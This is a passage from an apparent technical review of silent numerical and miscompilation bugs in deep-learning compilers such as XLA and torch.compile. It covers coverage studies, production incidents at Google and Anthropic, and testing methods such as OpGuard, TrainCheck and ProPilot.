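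Most of these runs produced a model about as accurate as one trained with the original code. Fewer than 60% of the bugs silently gave wrong numbers, because some had no effect on the calculation. In one case, the bug sent the program into the wrong branch, but both branches contained the same code. Other bugs did serious damage without an error message. One replaced a division with a multiplication, and the program reported an accuracy of 884,543, although accuracy can't exceed 1.

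Changes to comparisons made the program crash in 54% of cases, compared with 20% for changes to numbers. This fits the idea that bugs are easier to notice when they alter the path through a program than when they alter only values. But each faulty version ran just once, and training involves chance, so small effects on accuracy are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Does coverage predict bug-finding in other software?

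Researchers have long debated whether test suites with higher coverage are better at finding bugs in general. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted how many artificial bugs each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage caught more bugs, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and bugs caught was low to moderate.

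In 2020 Holmes and a larger group of researchers returned to the question in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They argued that comparing suites of equal size is unrealistic. A programmer who aims for higher coverage usually has to write more tests, so the extra tests are part of the benefit of using coverage as a goal. Both positions can be right, because coverage can be useful for deciding whether to write another test even if it is a weak indicator of which of two equally large suites is better.

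Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. The coverage a fuzzer achieved correlated very strongly with the number of bugs it found. But the ranking of fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with the ranking by bugs found, so the fuzzer with the highest coverage was not necessarily the best at finding bugs.

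These results come from software in which a fuzzer can usually recognise a failure by a crash or a violated memory check. Reaching new code is then often much of what is needed to find a bug, because no one has to decide what the right output is. The crashes FlashFuzz found in PyTorch and TensorFlow are also failures of this kind. To find wrong numbers, a tester also needs input values that expose the error and an oracle precise enough to detect it, and coverage provides neither.

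Coverage is therefore most useful in deep-learning software for finding crashes and for showing testers which code they have never run. For example, CRADLE, LEMON and Audee left most of PyTorch's operator code unexecuted. Whether coverage feedback also helps find silent bugs remains largely untested. Researchers could test this directly on Li and colleagues' 77 bugs by running the same fuzzer on the faulty versions of `torch.compile`, with coverage feedback on and then off, and counting how many of the bugs it finds each time. Both runs would use the same oracle and number of inputs.

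## What bugs in production systems show

Experiments mostly use bugs that researchers planted or developers have already fixed. Operators of large systems see the bugs that get past their own tests and change the results of a live service or an expensive training run. Cano and colleagues give the most detailed account, describing how Google tests XLA on its TPUs and which bugs the tests still miss.

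### What a million test runs leave out

XLA's source code contains more than 40,000 test definitions. Most bugs depend on details such as data types, tensor shapes and memory layouts, so Google varies these to produce nearly 200,000 distinct test cases. It runs each case on every system the case supports, including CPUs, simulators and several generations of TPU. Cano and colleagues estimate from a random sample of test runs that running the whole suite once takes well over a million executions.

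They give two reasons why silent miscompilations still escape. The first is how many ways XLA can compile a program. Nobody can list all the fused kernels that users' models might produce, and XLA makes further choices for each kernel, such as the size of the tiles and how many of them to hold in fast memory at once. If a kernel had 20 possible tile sizes, three levels of buffering and five on/off options, XLA could compile it in 20 × 3 × 2⁵, or 1,920, ways. A million executions could then test every version of about 520 kernels once. In a sample of around 200,000 graphs from Google's production systems, more than 40% had over 10,000 nodes, even with each fused kernel counted as a single node.

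Line coverage reveals little of this gap, because the same compiler code may cut a tensor into tiles of 128 or 256 elements, and a test using either size covers that code. Cano and colleagues attribute the escaped bugs to untested combinations, but they give no coverage figure for the suite, and some of the bugs may lie in lines that no test ran.

The second reason is that long training runs cost too much to repeat as part of regular testing. Some miscompilations show up only as slower learning or as a loss that becomes unstable late in training. A short test can miss such a bug even if it executes the faulty code and compares the output with a reference. Suppose a kernel makes some quantity 0.01% too large at every step. A test with a 1% tolerance would accept the result, but if the errors compounded, the quantity would be 2.7 times its correct value after 10,000 steps.

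### Where Google found its bugs

To find bugs that its test suite misses, Google compares different compilations of the same operations and has AI agents write new tests. When Cano and colleagues described this work in 2026, it had led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 were under review. The table shows which parts of XLA the reviewed fixes changed.

| Part of XLA | Share of fixes | Examples of mistakes |
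|---|---|---|
| Low-level code for the TPU's main cores | 43% | Corrupted masks, wrong comparisons of unsigned numbers, loops that return to the same tile |
| High-level simplifications and rewrites | 25% | Overflowing indices in nested slices, wrong loop counts |
| Precision and emulated arithmetic | 14% | Skipped conversions to narrower formats, overflow in complex trigonometry |
| Code for SparseCores, a second type of core on some TPUs | 10% | Wrongly packed numbers, faulty synchronization between cores |
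| Custom kernels | 8% | Duplicated transposes, mismatched layouts |

The lowest layer maps operations onto registers that hold 8 × 128 elements, determines which register positions a write may change, and organises the loops over tiles. Cano and colleagues say it is arguably the most complex part of the compiler.

Coverage-based testing can miss, for example, a bug where a kernel compares signed numbers as though they were unsigned. A 32-bit processor stores −1 as the same bits as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295, so the faulty comparison treats −1 as greater than 5. When neither number is negative, signed and unsigned comparisons give the same answer. Tests that only use positions from 0 upwards would therefore execute the faulty instruction and pass.

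The shares reflect where Google searched as well as where the bugs were. Without guidance, the AI agents tended to look for crashes, which are the easiest failures to recognise, and their reports threatened to take up all of the reviewers' time. Google steered the agents towards silent miscompilations. The vast majority of the resolved bugs were silent, as this steering would lead us to expect, so the result doesn't show that silent bugs are more common in XLA than crashes.

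How Google chose fixes to review may also have affected the shares. Some agents tested the low-level passes directly, so extra effort there could account for part of the 43%. A coordinating agent passed only the most severe fixes to the maintainers, and Google limited the number of lines a fix could change. A bug that needed a large redesign was therefore less likely to be counted. The smaller differences in the table mean little, since the gap between 10% and 8% would be about three bugs if the shares applied to exactly 142 bugs.

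The distribution of XLA fixes agrees with Li and colleagues' survey of `torch.compile` in one respect, since numerical bugs are a minority in both. At most 23% of the bugs in the survey were numerical, and 14% of the XLA fixes concerned precision and emulated arithmetic. Even that 14% includes some semantic bugs, such as mishandled division by zero in 64-bit integers. The two samples come from different compilers and very different searches, but both suggest that most silent compiler bugs would produce wrong results even in exact arithmetic.

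Some of the 142 bugs may not have affected anyone's work. To judge how serious a bug is, the agents add assertions to the faulty part of the compiler, then compile representative production models to see whether any of them reach it. A record of which code runs is useful here because the agents already know which code is wrong. Cano and colleagues don't say how many of the bugs had been reached by live models, but they describe two that harmed customers.

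### Partial sums that disappeared

One customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100 after an update to the XLA compiler. The update allowed XLA to fuse a convolution with a reduction even when a bitcast came between them. A reduction is an operation, such as a sum, that combines many elements into one, and a bitcast reinterprets data in memory without changing it.

A fused kernel of this kind builds up each tile of its output in a buffer in the TPU's fast memory. The kernel has to initialise the buffer on its first visit to a tile and add to the existing total on later visits. The convolution determines the order of the loops, which can return to the same tile several times, so XLA normally reserves a little memory to record which tiles the kernel has visited.

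To save a few bytes, XLA left out this record whenever the loop over the reduced dimension had only one step. A loop with one step can't return to a tile by itself, but another loop of the convolution in the customer's model had two steps and visited the same tile on both. Without the record, the kernel treated the second visit like the first. The table shows what would happen if the two visits contributed 30 and 12 to a sum.

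| Visit | Contribution | Buffer with the record | Buffer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 12 | 42 | 12 |

This was a missing branch, because XLA's condition didn't check the convolution's other loops. A test in which those loops also had only one step would cover the shortcut and pass. If a second loop has two steps, almost any input exposes the bug, because the result is right only when the lost contributions are zero.

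Google's daily search had already flagged wrong results in these kernels a few days before the customer's complaint became an emergency, but the engineers had not yet fixed the bug. According to Cano and colleagues, compiler engineers often doubt that a failure found with artificial programs or unusual settings can happen in a real model, but this incident showed that it can. A setting that XLA rarely uses today may also become its default after a later update.

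### A buffer initialised only once

The second incident also involved a buffer for partial results, this time in a reduction over windows of a tensor. The kernel received its input in packed chunks. With a packing factor of P, it should have initialised the buffer at steps 0, P, 2P and so on, but the code XLA generated initialised it only at step 0.

Suppose P is 2 and the kernel adds up six chunks that each contain the number 1. It should produce three separate totals of 2. If it initialises the buffer only at the start and the old contents remain, the totals are 2, 4 and 6 instead.

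A two-step loop would give the right answer. It would also exercise both outcomes of the faulty check, because the buffer needs initialising at step 0 but not at step 1. Even a tool that measured branch coverage inside the generated kernel could therefore report 100% for a test that missed the bug.

The bug affected a customer's nearest-neighbour search, which finds the items in a collection most similar to a query. The search silently lost about 30% of its top-ranked results. Such a search can still return a plausible list, so a user who doesn't already know the best matches has little reason to suspect a fault.

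This time Google's engineers had prioritized the warning from their daily search, and a fix was already on its way when the customer reported the problem. The fix restored recall, the share of the 1,000 best matches that the search finds, to more than 99%.

Cano and colleagues don't say how long either customer had been getting wrong results. Both failures were large enough for the customer to notice. If the search had lost 1% of its results instead of 30%, the customer might never have reported it, and the bug would have been known only from fuzzing.

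### Changed results for OLMo

The damage is less clear in a PyTorch example from Li and colleagues. They report that a bug in `torch.compile` kept the language model OLMo from converging on a good solution during training, and that the model's performance dropped sharply.

The cited PyTorch issue is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evaluations are tests that developers run at intervals during training to follow a model's progress. Lower scores could mean that the model had stopped learning, or that it was learning normally but the compiled evaluation code produced the wrong scores. A developer could tell these apart by evaluating the same saved parameters with and without the compiler. If only the compiled run gave low scores, the parameters would be sound.

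The title supports the conclusion that a compiler release changed a large project's measured results, which is narrower than the conclusion Li and colleagues draw from the incident. Either conclusion would matter to the developers, who use these results to decide whether to continue a run, change its settings or stop it.

### A missing word in Claude's answers

Companies seldom publish incident reports detailed enough to trace the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) is an exception, and the company says it doesn't typically share this much about its infrastructure. Anthropic runs its Claude language models on TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests to the wrong type of server, another came from a wrong setting on TPU servers, and the third was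 a bug in XLA.

The XLA bug affected how the model chose the next token (a word or part of a word). A language model calculates a probability for each possible token, then picks one at random. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens, just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a combined threshold such as 0.99. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable token.

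In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their code for TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to mixed number formats. The model calculated its probabilities in bfloat16, but the XLA compiler converted some operations to float32, which TPUs handle natively. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable therefore used slightly different numbers.

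For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4005 in float32, which rounds to about 0.4004 in bfloat16. If one operation finds the maximum in float32 and the next keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least that maximum, it compares 0.4004 with 0.4005 and drops the most likely token.

Anthropic concluded that this was not a bug in XLA. A compiler option, on by default, allows XLA to use more precision than the program asks for, and the mismatch was an expected consequence. Cano and colleagues treated the lost float16 residual, which had a similar cause, as a defect. In both cases, extra precision in one place broke a program that relied on two numbers being rounded the same way.

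In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a different bug, in an operation called approximate top-k.

Approximate top-k quickly finds the k most probable tokens by allowing mistakes among the least probable of them, which should hardly affect the answer. On TPUs, however, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token. If the three leading tokens had probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.02, losing the first would force the model to choose a token to which it had assigned a probability of at most 0.07.

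The operation failed only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, possibly because batch size can depend on how many other people are using the service. The failures also depended on which operations ran before or after the faulty one, and on whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools.

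Anthropic doesn't identify the mistake inside XLA, so we can't tell whether the failing cases followed the same path through the compiler as the others. But approximate top-k was already in use while the workaround hid the bug, so a test of the complete sampling code could have executed the faulty operation and still passed. The engineers eventually reproduced the failure in a small program that gave the right results on a CPU. Directly comparing CPU and TPU results could therefore have exposed the bug, if the test used an affected batch size.

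### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed it

Anthropic deployed the change that triggered the compiler bug on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). It first observed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September, nine or ten days later. It rolled back the change for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user complaints that fitted the same bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a precaution.

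The precision mismatch took much longer to explain. Anthropic added its workaround in December 2024 and identified the cause about eight months later, in a change dated 11 August 2025.

Anthropic took eight days to reverse the wrong setting on the TPU servers, even though the symptom was obvious. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English could contain a Thai word. Anthropic deployed it on 25 August and reversed it on 2 September. It has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

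Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks performance metrics, and has engineers try out the model. It also deploys the change to a small group first. These checks missed the degradation that users were reporting. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a wrong token in an explanation may lead to an odd phrase, but the model can still reach the right answer, and a benchmark that scores only the answer will count it as correct.

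Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide a bug because the resulting drop in score may be smaller than the variation due to chance. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 independent questions, the score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A bug that disturbed 1% of the answers and made half of the affected correct answers wrong would lower the score by only 0.4 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 points, half the size of that drop, would require about 40,000 questions.

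The three bugs also overlapped. They had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. The routing bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic made it worse. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations in which the failures had occurred.

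Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, whose performance penalty was much smaller than it had once been, and moved some other operations to float32. It also worked with XLA's developers on a fix for the compiler. To catch similar bugs earlier, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

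## Trials of tests and analyses that look at values

Finding one of these bugs takes both an input that makes a value wrong and a check that detects the wrong value. Coverage provides neither, so researchers and companies have tried many other methods, most of which provide only one. These methods can miss a bug because no input triggers it or because the check accepts any plausible number.

### Tolerances

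Most tests of tensor code compare a result a with a reference b and accept it if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, matters mainly when the reference value is close to zero. The relative tolerance, rtol, allows a larger difference for larger reference values. FlashFuzz uses an atol of 0.001 and an rtol of 0.01, so it accepts anything from 98.999 to 101.001 when the reference value is 100.

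With these settings, the test gives the wrong result on two of the earlier examples. XLA's compiled code returned 0 when the correct residual was 0.0000244. The test would pass because the difference is far below 0.001, even though the program lost the whole result. NVIDIA's A100 and L40S returned 0.0020 and 0 for the same product of two short vectors. The test would report a bug because the difference exceeds the allowance of about 0.001, although neither chip was faulty. With rtol at 0.01, no value of atol gets both cases right, because the test catches the lost residual only if atol is below about 0.000024 and accepts the two GPUs' results only if atol is at least about 0.002.

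The right tolerance depends on both the operator and how the program uses its result. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpGuard* that a difference of 0.0001 may be acceptable in a model's raw output scores but indicate a serious bug in a normalization constant. A looser tolerance also hides small, systematic errors, such as a few missing rows in a gradient.

A test can also use inputs for which the arithmetic is exact. To test an operator that computes a × b + c in the compiler TVM, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons*, use whole numbers between −5 and 5. No intermediate result is larger than 30, and float32 represents all of them exactly, so the test can require identical outputs. But such inputs never cause rounding, so they would have hidden the lost residual, which is 0 for every whole number that float16 can represent.

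### When both implementations are wrong

In differential testing, the reference b comes from a second implementation, so the test misses any mistake that both implementations share. Shared mistakes are more likely when the two have more code in common.

Google's daily search for XLA bugs compares very similar programs. XLA's autotuner compiles the same kernel with many different tile sizes and settings and times each version to find the fastest. Cano and colleagues added a check that compares each version's output with that of the compiler's default version. The autotuner runs all these versions anyway, so the check adds almost no computation, and it flagged both of the bugs that later harmed customers. However, it can't find a bug that affects every version equally. For example, XLA's faulty shortcut for cumulative sums is a rewrite of the graph, which normally happens before the autotuner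 chooses tile sizes, so every version would return the same wrong sums and pass the check.

A reference implementation that shares no code with the compiler, such as NumPy, would expose this bug. But someone has to provide one for every operator, and it may be slow. It can also contain the same mistake if its programmers used the same unstable formula.

### Algebraic properties

Some tests need no second implementation because they check an algebraic property. For example, adding the same number to every input should not change softmax's outputs. The softmax with the wrong sign gives the right answer for the inputs 0 and 1, but adding 1000 to both produces NaN. In this case, the property provides both the failing input and a way to recognise the failure.

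Such a test is easy to get wrong. Swapping the operands is safe for addition but not for subtraction. Regrouping a sum changes its rounding, and replacing √(x²) with x is wrong for negative numbers. Qiu and colleagues' tool, ProPilot, therefore stores 13 such properties and three more general checks as templates, each with the conditions under which it is valid. It also has 20 recipes for test data, such as values at the limits of a number format. A language model chooses an operator, a property and a recipe, then fills in the code. The same model reviews the test in a separate step before it runs, and a record of past tests steers the model towards combinations it hasn't tried.

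Qiu and colleagues ran ProPilot with six language models for six hours each on TVM, ONNX-MLIR (a compiler for models in the ONNX exchange format) and GeneSys (a research compiler for specialised chips). ProPilot found 96 distinct faults, compared with 13 when the same models wrote tests without it. Twenty-five of the 96 silently produced wrong outputs, while none of the 13 did. All 25 came from tests written by GPT-6.1 and Opus 5.5, so the templates did not make up for a weaker model.

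One of the faults was in ONNX-MLIR's SpaceToDepth operator, which cuts each channel of an image into small blocks and turns each position in a block into a separate channel. DepthToSpace reverses this, so applying one after the other should restore the original. If the two channels of a 2 × 2 image contain a, b, c, d and e, f, g, h, the correct order after SpaceToDepth is a, e, b, f, c, g, d, h. ONNX-MLIR returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h. With a single channel the two orders are the same, so a one-channel test would run the faulty line and pass. The round trip exposed the bug because DepthToSpace did not contain a matching mistake, which would have cancelled the error.

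Property tests can miss a bug even without such a coincidence. In one faulty version of TVM, the maximum operation returns the smaller of two numbers. Like the maximum, the minimum does not depend on the order or grouping of its operands, and the minimum of x and x is x, so tests of all three properties would pass. Comparing the result for a single pair of different numbers with NumPy's would reveal the bug.

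Qiu and colleagues' second experiment used 161 versions of TVM that each contained one known fault. ProPilot with GPT-5.5 detected 100 of the faults, and GPT-5.5 alone detected 53 after the researchers had repaired its outdated function calls. Comparing outputs with a reference was enough to detect 85 of the 100, and checking the output's shape found another 11. In the search for new faults, by contrast, algebraic relations were the first to detect 18 of the 33 silent symptoms that the two successful models found, counting each model separately.

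ProPilot may also have helped by spreading the tests over more operators. Of the valid TVM tests that GPT-6.1 generated on its own, 94% were for addition.

On GeneSys with GPT-6.1, 45 of ProPilot's 160 alarms (28%) were false, all because the tests used features that the compiler explicitly does not support. In Cano and colleagues' experience, compiler engineers start ignoring warnings when even 5% are false. ProPilot can also be slow. With one of the smaller models, it took about 11 minutes to write and review a typical test and produced only 19 tests for GeneSys in six hours.

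On TVM, 62 tests exposed what Qiu and colleagues call numerical instability, which the 96 faults do not include. For example, TVM computes the hyperbolic sine as (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. For x = 10⁻⁸, both exponentials round to 1 in float32, so the formula gives 0 instead of 10⁻⁸. This is a numerical bug by the usual definition, so the method can find more numerical bugs than are counted in the 96.

### Rules for training runs

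A training run has other properties to check. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues) describes a bug in the training of BLOOM-176B, a language model that the company Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. The training software split most layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of the small normalization layers. These copies should have stayed identical, but a library called DeepSpeed limited the size of the gradients for these layers on the first GPU only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the developers did not notice the bug for ten days.

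A check that the copies are equal would have detected a mismatch almost immediately. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to find such rules automatically. It records runs of correct training programs, such as PyTorch's own examples, and checks them for general patterns, such as two values staying equal or one call following another. It then infers when each rule applies. The equality rule is valid only for layers that every GPU stores in full, and would raise constant false alarms on layers that the software splits across GPUs.

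In the trial of SemLoc, Daikon learned its rules from the faulty function itself, so some of them described the fault. TrainCheck can avoid this because it learns its rules from other programs and applies them to the one being checked. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent training errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training iteration. It also found six previously unknown bugs, all of which developers confirmed.

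TrainCheck's checks extend beyond compilers and frameworks. Of the 88 silent training errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, 32% came from users' own code and only 8% from compilers. But a rule that requires copies to be equal doesn't test whether they are right. If a miscompiled kernel returned the same slightly wrong number on every GPU, the copies would still match. TrainCheck also depends on examples that are free of the bug, and it has to record and check values throughout the training run.

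### Comparing runs bit for bit

Zhou and colleagues' system, OpGuard, avoids tolerances by requiring two training runs to match exactly. They developed it with ByteDance, where a training run on about a thousand GPUs had triggered an alarm after more than 3,000 steps because the overall size of its gradients looked wrong. Experts spent five days repeating the run, changing options and swapping kernels, but did not find the cause.

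The bug had been in PyTorch for seven years, in a kernel that calculates gradients for the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each token. The kernel had a race condition, meaning that its result depended on which thread reached the memory first. With rare patterns of tokens, it corrupted a few numbers on one GPU. The next training step used the damaged rows and spread the error to other GPUs. The loss was identical to a correct run's at step 3,080 and differed by only 0.00001 at step 3,081. A race can occur even when the threads execute the same lines as usual, so measuring coverage would probably not have helped.

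OpGuard computes a short fingerprint of the input and output tensors of each of the model's main operators. It compares the fingerprints from two runs and reports the first pair that differs. An early version did not check gradient kernels, so when the same race occurred in a later run, it flagged the next read of the damaged table. The engineers then traced the fault to the kernel with a quick experiment.

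This works only if harmless differences don't change any bits. The two runs must perform the same mathematical computation on the same data, starting from the same saved parameters. Engineers must also keep the random seeds, the choice of library kernels, the number formats and the order in which GPUs add up their partial results the same in both runs. OpGuard doesn't control thread timing, because a correct kernel should return the same bits regardless of timing.

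Finally, the comparison must use tensors that every valid implementation produces, such as the output of an attention block, not temporary values inside a fused kernel. The two runs may fuse operators differently, but a skipped rounding or an FMA that changes one of the compared tensors counts as a difference.

Zhou and colleagues report all 20 production failures on which ByteDance's engineers used OpGuard. This table groups the failures by cause, based on the paper's descriptions.

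| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Races between threads or streams of GPU work | 5 | The embedding kernel |
| Kernels that varied from run to run | 2 | A setting for repeatable results was off |
| Different arithmetic in two implementations | 4 | Two versions of an optimizer added numbers differently |
| Mistakes in recomputing intermediate values | 2 | A missing transpose |
| Wrong state, settings or layout | 5 | Validation overwrote tensors that training still needed |
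| Faulty hardware | 2 | A processor flipped one bit |

Not all of these failures are bugs in the usual sense. One arose because two groups of machines added partial sums in different orders, as the A100 and L40S do. OpGuard can show where two runs begin to differ, but an engineer still has to decide whether either run is wrong.

Exact comparison helped locate the causes. When the researchers removed the controls on randomness and ordering and replaced exact comparison with a tolerance of 0.00001, OpGuard pinpointed only ten of the 20 failures. With a tolerance of 0.001, it pinpointed seven. For 11 failures with good records, diagnosis took four hours to 14 days by hand and five to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The OpGuard times are engineers' estimates and cover inspecting the result but not rerunning the training.

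The fingerprint combines all of a tensor's bits with XOR, an operation that returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. Changing any single bit always changes the fingerprint, but reordering the values may not. If ONNX-MLIR's faulty SpaceToDepth had been part of one of these models, its output would have had the right fingerprint, because it contained the right numbers in the wrong places. OpGuard would have detected the error only when a later operator used them. Two identical errors in a tensor can also cancel out.

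OpGuard makes training take 1.25 to 1.45 times as long in its usual mode, and nearly twice as long when it checks every operator. Saving the full tensors would slow training by a factor of about 3,000. The method also needs a suitable second run for comparison. Repeating the same program can reveal a race, because a race often corrupts one run and not the next. A bug that always gives the same wrong answer would pass that comparison, so engineers would need to compare against a version without the bug. Smaller replays can also miss bugs. A failure on 1,024 machines disappeared when engineers repeated the run on 512, because they had left out the faulty machine.

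### Searching for NaN with gradients

All these checks still need an input that triggers the bug. GRIST, an early method published by Yan, Chen and colleagues in 2021, uses gradients to find inputs that produce NaN or infinity.

Suppose a program applies softmax to two inputs and takes the logarithm of the first probability, p₁. The logarithm fails only if p₁ is 0. A search that uses slopes to reduce p₁ can start with both inputs at 0, where p₁ is 0.5. The slope of p₁ is 0.25 with respect to the first input and −0.25 with respect to the second, so the search lowers the first input and raises the second. When the gap between them reaches about 104, p₁ rounds to 0 in float32 and the logarithm returns −∞. Random inputs between −10 and 10 would never produce a gap that large. A framework can calculate the slopes with the automatic differentiation it already uses for training, so the search needs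 little new code.

The slope shrinks as the search gets closer. At a gap of 20 it is only about 0.000000002, so the search stalls unless it takes larger steps. More importantly, the search needs a known failing input to aim for. Logarithms and divisions have such inputs, but a kernel that returns 26 when the answer is 259 does not. There is also no gradient for a tensor's layout, its number format or the number of times a program has called a model.

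Testers now also use gradients to find inputs that don't produce NaN or infinity, because these values can hide differences between two implementations. NNSmith, one of the five fuzzers tested on known bugs in `torch.compile`, does this.

### Varying layouts and shared memory

*Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow* (Ge, Mu and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to properties that have no gradient. Its tool, FlowMuT, runs a model and records the values, shape, number format and memory layout of each tensor that passes between operators, and whether the tensor shares memory with another. In one example, an attention computation works when its inputs are separate copies but fails when they are views of the same memory. A tool that recorded only the operators and their connections would treat the two cases as identical.

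FlowMuT can make 147 kinds of changes to a model, such as inserting a copy so that two tensors no longer share memory. It uses the recorded values to rule out invalid changes. For example, making two parts of an attention layer share one tensor preserves the result only if the two parts were already equal. With these checks, 96.7% of the remaining changes were valid, compared with 86.4% without them.

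The researchers ran FlowMuT and three competing tools on 14 models in both PyTorch and MindSpore, for 12 hours on each model in each framework. FlowMuT found 79 bugs, DevMuT 28, COMET 23 and LEMON 12. FlowMuT's findings led to 55 new bug reports, of which developers had confirmed 41. The 55 reports cover 31 crashes, all in MindSpore, and 18 numerical errors, 12 of them in PyTorch. The other six concern properties such as a tensor's number format or the state of the random-number generator.

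In one of the PyTorch cases, compiled code for the inverse hyperbolic cosine returned infinity for finite inputs. The textbook formula, log(x + √(x² − 1)), would also return infinity in float32 for x = 10²⁰ because x² overflows, although the correct answer is about 46.7.

FlowMuT tracks both values and coverage, so its success does not show that tracking values is better. After each test, it rewards its selection algorithm for new events in the framework's control flow, such as a new choice by the dispatcher. It also executed 48.1% of the frameworks' C++ lines, compared with 41.5% for DevMuT. When FlowMuT chose changes at random, the variety of tensor states hardly fell, but line coverage dropped to 33.3%. Ge, Mu and colleagues did not report how many bugs the random version found, so we can't tell which kind of guidance mattered more.

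A FlowMuT test takes about 10.6 seconds to generate and run, roughly twice as long as a DevMuT test. FlowMuT detects wrong numbers mainly by comparing results from different modes of the same framework, such as eager and compiled PyTorch. It can therefore miss a wrong result that is the same in both modes, unless the result contradicts the documentation.

### Patterns from earlier bugs

Testers can also use past bugs to choose inputs. AlignGuard applies the bug patterns from Li and colleagues' survey and found 23 previously unreported bugs in `torch.compile`. TransFuzz applies patterns from old bug reports to other operators with similar functions and has found 79 bugs.

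ProPilot does something similar within a single search. ONNX-MLIR crashed on a test that wrote the last axis of a normalization operator as −1. ProPilot then tried the same notation on a related operator and found a similar crash.

A tester can derive both an input and a check from each pattern. For example, if a report describes a view that kept its old values after an in-place change, the tester can create a view, change it in place and inspect the other tensor. The method is therefore well suited to silent bugs, but it depends on someone having noticed and explained a similar bug before. It is least likely to help with new kinds of optimisation, which have no bug reports yet.

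### Calling a compiled model more than once

A test that calls a compiled model only once would miss the untracked-counter bug, which first gave a wrong result on the fifth call. To catch such bugs, a test must make the same series of calls to the eager and compiled versions, starting from the same state, and compare the results after every call. It could also clear the compiler's stored graphs before repeating the call that failed. If the result is then correct, the compiler probably reused an outdated graph.

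The test must also compare gradients, which can go missing even when the output is right, and the state of the random-number generator. For example, FlowMuT found a compiled pooling operator that used random numbers differently from the eager version. A test might not detect this until the program drew its next random number.

The number of possible tests grows quickly with the number of calls. If each call can take one of ten forms, with different input shapes or with gradients on or off, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls. Testers can try only a few of these, so they need some idea of which changes the guards might have missed. Calling the model again also does not expose a bug that gives the same wrong answer every time if the eager version has it too.

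### Safe inputs at Google

When a large model gives a wrong result on a TPU, Google's engineers first need to find which of thousands of kernels is responsible. Cano and colleagues' tools cut the graph into pieces and run each piece separately with artificial inputs. Random inputs cause many false alarms, because a piece may receive numbers that would never reach it in the full model. If a piece starts with a square root, for instance, half of all random inputs may be negative and produce NaN.

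The tools therefore calculate safe ranges by working backwards from the end of the piece. Suppose the piece multiplies its inputs by 4, takes their exponentials and adds up 1,000 of them. The sum must stay below 3.4 × 10³⁸, the largest float32 number, so each exponential must stay below 3.4 × 10³⁵. The argument of each exponential must then be below about 81.8, and the original input below about 20.4. This calculation needs only one pass through the piece, so it takes much less computation than generating random inputs until some are suitable.

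Some infinities are intentional, such as the −∞ that attention layers often use to mask positions the model should ignore. So the tools trace each infinite or NaN output to see whether it comes from such a constant. They also exclude memory that the kernel never wrote to.

The software reference also reproduces the TPU's approximations of functions such as the exponential and its rounding of tiny numbers to zero, which removes further false alarms but can hide bugs. A reference that evaluated XLA's formula for the hyperbolic tangent and reproduced the same behaviour would also return 0 for an input of 44. Safe ranges can hide bugs too, because they exclude the inputs for which a compiler might handle overflow wrongly.

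The tools first compare each piece with an unfused version on the TPU and pass it if the two match. Otherwise, they compare it with the slower, independent software reference on a CPU. This saves time, but if the fused and unfused versions share a bug, the piece passes without being checked against the reference.

### Looking inside an intact kernel

Once engineers know which kernel is wrong, they have to find the faulty operation inside it. Saving the intermediate values to main memory is unreliable because it splits the kernel and may make the bug disappear, as it did with the lost float16 residual.

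Cano and colleagues' tool pauses the TPU core as it enters the kernel, then steps through the unmodified code and reads each operation's results from the registers. The reference has already calculated all the expected intermediate values. The tool reassembles the register contents into tensors, compares each with its expected value and discards it before moving on.

Storing every tensor of a model with 10,000 operations would take too much memory, so the tools first record only each tensor's minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation. These four numbers take up 16 bytes, compared with 67 million bytes for a 4,096 by 4,096 float32 matrix. Engineers then save full tensors only around the place where the numbers first diverge. Like OpGuard's fingerprint, the four numbers stay the same if a bug only rearranges a tensor's elements.

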